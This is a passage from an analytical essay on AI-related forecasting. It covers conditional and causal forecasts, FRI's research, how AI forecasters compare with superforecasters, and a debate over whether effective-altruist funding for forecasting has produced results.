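Forecasters have responded by writing questions about policies. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a policy is adopted or an event occurs, such as the chance of a serious cyberattack if AI companies adopt a certain safeguard. FRI's chief executive says these are often the most helpful forecasts for decision makers. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools likewise distinguished consequential questions from ones that guide action. Learning that a candidate's chance of winning an election has risen from 45% to 60% doesn't help most people decide what to do, but an estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax bears directly on whether to adopt that tax.

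Conditional forecasts can still mislead, because policymakers do not adopt policies at random. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and a safety law would halve the chance of disaster either way, from 40% to 20% if AI is dangerous and from 4% to 2% if it is fairly safe. Legislators pass the law 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is fairly safe. An accurate forecaster would put the chance of disaster at about 16% if the law passes and 11% if it does not. Someone who compared those two numbers would oppose a law that halves the risk. They need a causal forecast, which estimates the effect of passing the law while everything else stays the same. A prediction market cannot pay out on that directly, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

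Alexander reports that one possible remedy is to include more of the background conditions in the forecast. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but feasible for AI. FRI is testing how well AI does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Finding questions that would change minds

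FRI has also tried to improve the choice of questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own view. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. They measured what share of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer to each question would remove on average.

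| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut off many people's assets, votes, movement or internet access | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| An effort to align superhuman AI succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
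| A language model reaches a chess milestone | Platforms | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving in 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

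This is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter, although only seven or eight people rated the questions, and all were fairly sceptical of extinction risk. The platforms had not been trying to find informative questions, so a deliberate attempt should do better. The interviews also brought up neglected subjects such as harms from AI, which made up 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions and 7% on the platform questions.

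The results are less encouraging for decision-makers. FRI's "value of information" measure counts changes in belief, including ones too small to change any decision. It also assumes that people learn the answer to a question, while a forecast made today gives them only a probability. The most informative answer in the table would arrive after AI had killed many people. McCaslin and colleagues treat the events partly as warning signs, which makes sense if someone has decided in advance how to respond to them. They also acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work.

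### Cheap answers from AI

AI could remove much of that labour, and it now forecasts about as well as very good human forecasters. In early 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasting. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

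Another test gave a similar result in December. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* cites an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and argues that the top systems may also be relying on prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench had significantly beaten the market price it was given. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so this is a weakness of the test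 as much as of the AI systems. Whether the systems rely on prices matters most for private questions, which have no market price to copy. Wilson's result offers some reassurance that the bots' skill is real, since they improved so much in two years against professionals answering the same questions.

Alexander estimates that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, and FRI's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Policy researchers could ask an AI exactly what they wanted to know, give it confidential documents and get a detailed explanation. This would ease two of Lifland's bottlenecks, because a bot can work on an important question for as long as its user will pay and can share its reasoning freely. If forecasts cost almost nothing, the donor in the earlier example could afford many that probably won't change any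 decision.

But the donor had already found two projects and worked out what each was worth if AGI came early or late. An accurate answer about AGI would not reveal a third, better project. AI could help here too, by proposing hundreds of possible events, estimating how much each would change the chance of some outcome and ranking them, much as FRI did with interviews. However, such a ranking tends to favour the most exaggerated estimates. It also depends on conditional forecasts, and when FRI tested AI on those about a year ago, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters.

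Easily obtained answers therefore help most when someone already knows which options they are choosing between. The officials the Swift Centre's director described don't know their options, and the tool builders' experience suggests that giving them more probabilities won't change that. They could ask an AI which questions to ask, but it is hard to judge whether its suggestions are good. ForecastBench scores answers to questions that its organisers or other platforms chose, so it doesn't test whether an AI can choose good questions. Coefficient Giving was still seeking benchmarks for AI tools that generate relevant questions when it stopped taking applications in February 2026.

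## Has forecasting earned its charitable funding?

Open Philanthropy was already funding forecasting when it made the subject an official focus area in 2024. Lifland criticized that earlier funding in a comment on Tereick's announcement. He wrote that the forecasting platforms Metaculus and INFER had shown little public benefit for their cost, whether judged by their usefulness to important decision-makers, the activity of their users or the quality of the reasoning. He acknowledged that private influence might make up for this, but he doubted it. He had also been somewhat addicted to Metaculus and then to Manifold, and he wasn't sure that time spent on such sites was more valuable than whatever their users would otherwise have done.

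Lifland thought EA often overrated superforecasters. He guessed that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time. Grantmakers also forecast what a grant will achieve, and he expected most people to agree that they do this much better than superforecasters would. He was more excited about AI forecasting tools, and about risk estimates from people who have a strong forecasting record and know AI well.

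Another reader asked where the money had gone, since they had seen nothing like three teams of three forecasters competing on AI timelines. Someone from Open Philanthropy replied that the organization had made past grants partly to inform its own decisions, and that one of its largest forecasting grants had gone to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which is not a platform. Forecasts can be useful to the funder that buys them without outsiders seeing the benefit, so public evidence probably understates it.

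### Abramovitch's argument

When Abramovitch published *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* in April 2026, he thought donors had waited long enough. He first objects that people in EA ask how forecasting could improve decisions, when they should start with a problem and then look for the right tool. He compares them to cryptocurrency enthusiasts searching for a use for the blockchain.

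Abramovitch puts EA spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million, so a lack of money can't explain the lack of results. Some donors make risky grants in the hope that a few will succeed spectacularly, but he argues that this strategy requires them to stop when the successes don't come. Donors to other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. But he knows of almost no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors ultimately care about.

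He also thinks that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for markets on important questions. Most has instead gone to platforms and tools. Investors have put billions into Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on basketball players and five-minute moves in the price of bitcoin. One reply was that commercial markets are unlikely to cover what donors want to know, such as how many hens will be in cages if cultivated meat succeeds. That is a good reason to subsidise particular questions, but it only weakly supports building another platform.

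Abramovitch thinks forecasting still gets funded because it has become part of EA culture. He describes it as a game in which people get to be right when others are wrong, and says that moving a market on AI from 57% to 53% can feel like improving the world's knowledge. He plays board games too, but doesn't pretend that they help anyone. He estimates that people have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting. At $50,000 each, 2,000 person-years would be worth as much as all the grants he counted, although much of that time presumably replaced other hobbies.

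A commenter pointed out that most forecasting money comes from budgets for AI and other long-term risks, and that donors would not otherwise have spent it on bed nets. This weakens the comparison with hens and malaria. The fairer comparison is with AI safety work, where results are also hard to count. Another commenter noticed that Abramovitch's list of successes in other causes included no advance in technical AI safety.

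### How much donors spent

The Swift Centre objected to the post's claim that the Centre and the Good Judgment Project had received millions in funding. It said it had not received millions and had earned most of its income from clients. Abramovitch replied that he had added up totals from the funder's spreadsheets and would correct the post.

Public grant records suggest he overstated some other figures too. The largest grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, is $10.08 million over three years from February 2025. Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also lists $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 and $8 million for ARLIS, a US intelligence research laboratory. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus.

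| Recipient | Abramovitch's description | Total of listed grants |
|---|---|---|
| FRI | Tens of millions | $17.8 million |
| Metaculus | Millions per year | $11.9 million |
| ARLIS | Not mentioned | $8.0 million |
| Sage, which makes forecasting tools | Millions | $0.55 million |
| Good Judgment | Millions, together with the Swift Centre | $0.46 million |

With a few smaller grants, the listed total comes to about $40 million. The lists have gaps, and a commenter reported that the Forecasting Fund gave $15.9 million in 2025 alone. If that includes FRI's $10.08 million, it adds at most $5.8 million, bringing the total to about $46 million. The rest of Abramovitch's $100 million would have to come from missing records, other donors, investments in companies such as Manifold, or grants under other labels. He later said that AI safety funds pay for still more forecasting. Open Philanthropy's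 $1.07 million grant for FRI's panel of AI experts, which came from its AI budget, is at least one clear example. His total could be right on a broad definition of forecasting, but the available records account for less than half of it.

Another commenter guessed that AI forecasting gets about $10 million a year, even counting *AI 2027* and METR, while animal welfare donors spend less than $2 million a year on forecasting. The 2025 figure looks much higher than the $10 million guess partly because FRI's grant covers three years. Spreading that grant evenly would bring 2025 down to about $9 million.

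Even $46 million is enough for donors to expect results. The founder whose clients ignored their forecasts defended the spending on government projects, some of which the founder's company had worked on, arguing that $8 million is a small budget for changing how a federal agency works. Just getting a meeting with officials who control budgets can require hiring former senior officials to make introductions, and contracts then take months or prove impossible to get. But the founder agreed that critics could fairly say the bets hadn't succeeded.

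### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026, before Abramovitch published his post, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The announcement was an update to its call for AI forecasting proposals, on which it had planned to spend $8–10 million. It now expected to support fewer projects. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. It gave no reason in the February update or in its notice that the fund was inactive, so the closure doesn't show that it agrees with its critics.

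Abramovitch had kept his post in draft for three years and was happy to see the fund close. He still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. One reader thought the remaining grants would probably be more useful, because forecasting projects would now have to meet the same criteria as other projects applying to the same fund. Sempere disclosed that a grant related to his forecasting newsletter would not be renewed.

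New funding has since become available on a smaller scale. EA Funds launched a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million to start, mainly for work on AI safety and governance but also for other fields, including forecasting. It expects most grants to be below $150,000, enough for a pilot project but not an institute.

### What FRI says it has changed

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, shared many of Abramovitch's concerns but was more positive about what forecasting had achieved. His example that is easiest to check is FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Participants predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks explained little of why people disagreed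 about AI's impact. Rosenberg said these findings partly inspired Open Philanthropy to request proposals for better benchmarks. Its staff told FRI that the tournament had played a role, and they cited it in the public announcement.

This is a real effect on a funder's behaviour. It is still some way from what Abramovitch asked for, because the funder might have commissioned better benchmarks anyway, and someone would have to show that the new ones improved later decisions. (FRI also received $100,000 from Open Philanthropy through a call for benchmarks of AI agents, possibly the same one.)

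Most of Rosenberg's other examples are confidential, and he described two without details. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, especially against the use of AI to make biological weapons. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials, who became interested after ForecastBench results suggested that AI could soon match the best human forecasters. The public evidence he listed included citations in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports and major newspapers, and presentations to bodies such as the US Congressional Budget Office.

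Abramovitch warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it, and offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the private evidence. He wanted FRI to estimate how much money each changed decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made the change. Another critic said that claiming forecasts had informed a policy was not enough, because nobody had shown whether the effect was good or bad. Rosenberg agreed that confidentiality made it harder to establish FRI's impact publicly. FRI shows its case studies to its funders. Their judgment is some evidence of impact, since they can see the details and have other uses for the money, but other donors have to take it on trust. FRI has also set targets for prominent citations, but a citation shows only that someone found the forecast worth mentioning.

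Rosenberg argues more broadly that critics should compare FRI with think tanks and with organisations that publish data for everyone, such as Our World in Data. Such work gives many users a small benefit each. Governments and donors will spend many billions on AI policy, so he considers it reasonable to spend a very small fraction on finding out whose expectations to trust. Economists, for instance, have a lot of influence over how governments will respond to AI's effects on jobs and growth. If FRI records economists' forecasts now, governments can later check whether the economists deserved that influence.

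This argument depends on how much spending the forecasts affect. Suppose forecasting costs $16 million a year and influences $1 billion of other spending. It pays for itself if it makes that spending 1.6% more effective, which seems achievable. If it influences only $50 million, it has to make that spending 32% more effective, which is much harder. The think-tank comparison doesn't show which case is more realistic. Rosenberg himself found most attempts to evaluate think tanks disappointing, and critics can reply that donors may be overfunding think tanks too.

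He conceded that FRI's superforecasters and experts had often underestimated AI progress, and that FRI was still looking for better forecasters. He said its studies included too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so they didn't properly test that view against more gradual ones. He added that forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, which often don't exist. He called the impact so far "far from the dream" and was unsure whether it would ever be large enough. He promised a fuller account of FRI's work.

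There is at least one public example outside AI. GiveWell (2025), which recommends charities, collected forecasts about cuts to US health aid from 25 superforecasters, 11 outside experts and members of the public on Metaculus. It concluded that large cuts were plausible but that nobody could predict future changes with any confidence. GiveWell planned to keep collecting forecasts as one of many inputs, so it considered them useful, but it did not attribute any particular grant to them.

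### When influence could do harm

Everyone in this exchange wanted evidence that forecasts influence decisions, but influence is bad if the forecasts are wrong. One commenter said the superforecasters in FRI's tournament had given only a 1% chance of human extinction from AI, and called the figure ludicrous. The commenter suspected that FRI's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse, and also thought that informing those policies was hardly a success because they were either poor or ignored for profit.

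Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. A company persuaded by a forecast that the risk is 1% will expect the safeguard to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, and may decide that this isn't worth a long delay. If the true risk is 10%, the safeguard would reduce it by one percentage point. The forecast would then have changed the decision, as forecasters hope, but made it much worse. If the true risk is 1% and the company had believed it was 10%, the same forecast would keep it from mistakenly accepting a long delay.

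Rosenberg replied that FRI's work with companies had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and subject experts largely agree. If so, the extinction estimate probably did little direct damage. But their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because both groups have underestimated AI progress. Someone who thinks the 1% estimate is far too low also has a reason to want less funding for FRI, no matter how many officials read its reports.

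### Paying for better habits

A superforecaster who works as a researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, defended some forecasting grants but agreed that EA had been more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified. The researcher saw little value in paying for more precision, because no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. The researcher also argued that employers would pay good forecasters more if such precision were valuable outside finance.

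The researcher had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed regarded the accurate forecasts as a side effect. They valued the work of producing them, which requires staff to write useful questions, bring disagreements into the open and break their reasoning into parts that colleagues can compare. On this view, donors are paying for institutions that reason well, and a good Brier score is a sign that they do.

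This answers part of Abramovitch's criticism, because an institution could make better decisions without any single forecast deserving the credit. It also makes failure harder to detect, since anyone can say that staff are thinking more clearly, and the think tank might have got the same benefit from ordinary training in argument. The researcher thought it was too early to know whether past grants had worked. The Swift Centre's representative agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it misallocated to platforms and research, and complained that donors had never funded direct work with decision-makers. Even if past grants were disappointing, a different kind of grant might still work.

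### Three smart people and a planned trial

One commenter had often posted questions on Metaculus but received too few answers to learn much, and proposed that donors pay forecasters to answer important questions. A sceptic replied, "I think you can just ask 3 smart people what they think". A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, objected that asking three people is itself forecasting, and that people know how well it works because somebody studied it.

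There is a simple way to see what three people can provide. Suppose everyone shares an error b, and each person also has an independent error with variance σ². The expected squared error of an average of n people is:

b² + σ²/n

Asking three people instead of one removes two-thirds of the independent part, five people remove 80%, and ten remove 90%. Three well-chosen people therefore provide most of what a crowd can, and averaging hundreds of tournament participants adds little more. Adding people doesn't reduce the shared error, b². On AI this error seems large, since nearly all the forecasters Todd examined had underestimated progress.

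Research can help correct shared errors. In the researcher's own data, averaging reduced the squared error by about 60%, and small adjustments for known biases removed about 60% of the rest, leaving about 16% of the original error. But the platform's forecasters are often experts in the subject, and another commenter doubted that technical questions on a general site like Metaculus would benefit as much.

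The same researcher is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making, and knew of no earlier one. It could show whether people who receive forecasts choose differently from similar people who don't, which neither citations nor confidential case studies can establish. The researcher also suggested estimating what share of an organisation's budget forecasts inform and how much they change it. Organisations known to the researcher that have shown some interest in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, but the researcher expects the vast majority to do nothing substantive with them. Abramovitch distrusted any calculation that multiplies a small percentage by a huge sum. The researcher replied that the percentage would be a trackable share of actual spending, not a guess at a small probability.

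### *AI 2027* and crying wolf

*AI 2027* is the most widely read forecasting work in this debate. Popular YouTube videos draw on it, and one professional forecaster believed that the US Vice President had read it. The Swift Centre's representative said that its forecasters had also worked on the scenario, so judgmental forecasting deserves some credit for the scenario's reach. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that it had changed anything the Vice President did.

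Abramovitch feared that people who work on AI safety would end up like the boy who cried wolf. His examples were the scenario's predictions that staff would be redundant in June 2027 and that robots would fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. He expected such predictions to fail even given twice as long, and offered to bet that robots would occupy less than 20% of the oceans at the end of 2032.

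Lifland also worried about lost credibility, and put the chance of robots covering that much ocean by then at only about a third. But he guessed that if human staff became redundant in 2030, many readers would still give the scenario some credit for describing what happened. Most of the reaction so far had focused on whether events were moving in the scenario's direction, and he acknowledged that the reaction could change if events stopped moving that way.

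The June 2027 prediction looks less outlandish than it did in April, now that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human researchers during 2027. An error of a few months would probably do little harm. But if human staff are still essential in 2029, officials who took the scenario seriously may ignore a later, better-founded warning.
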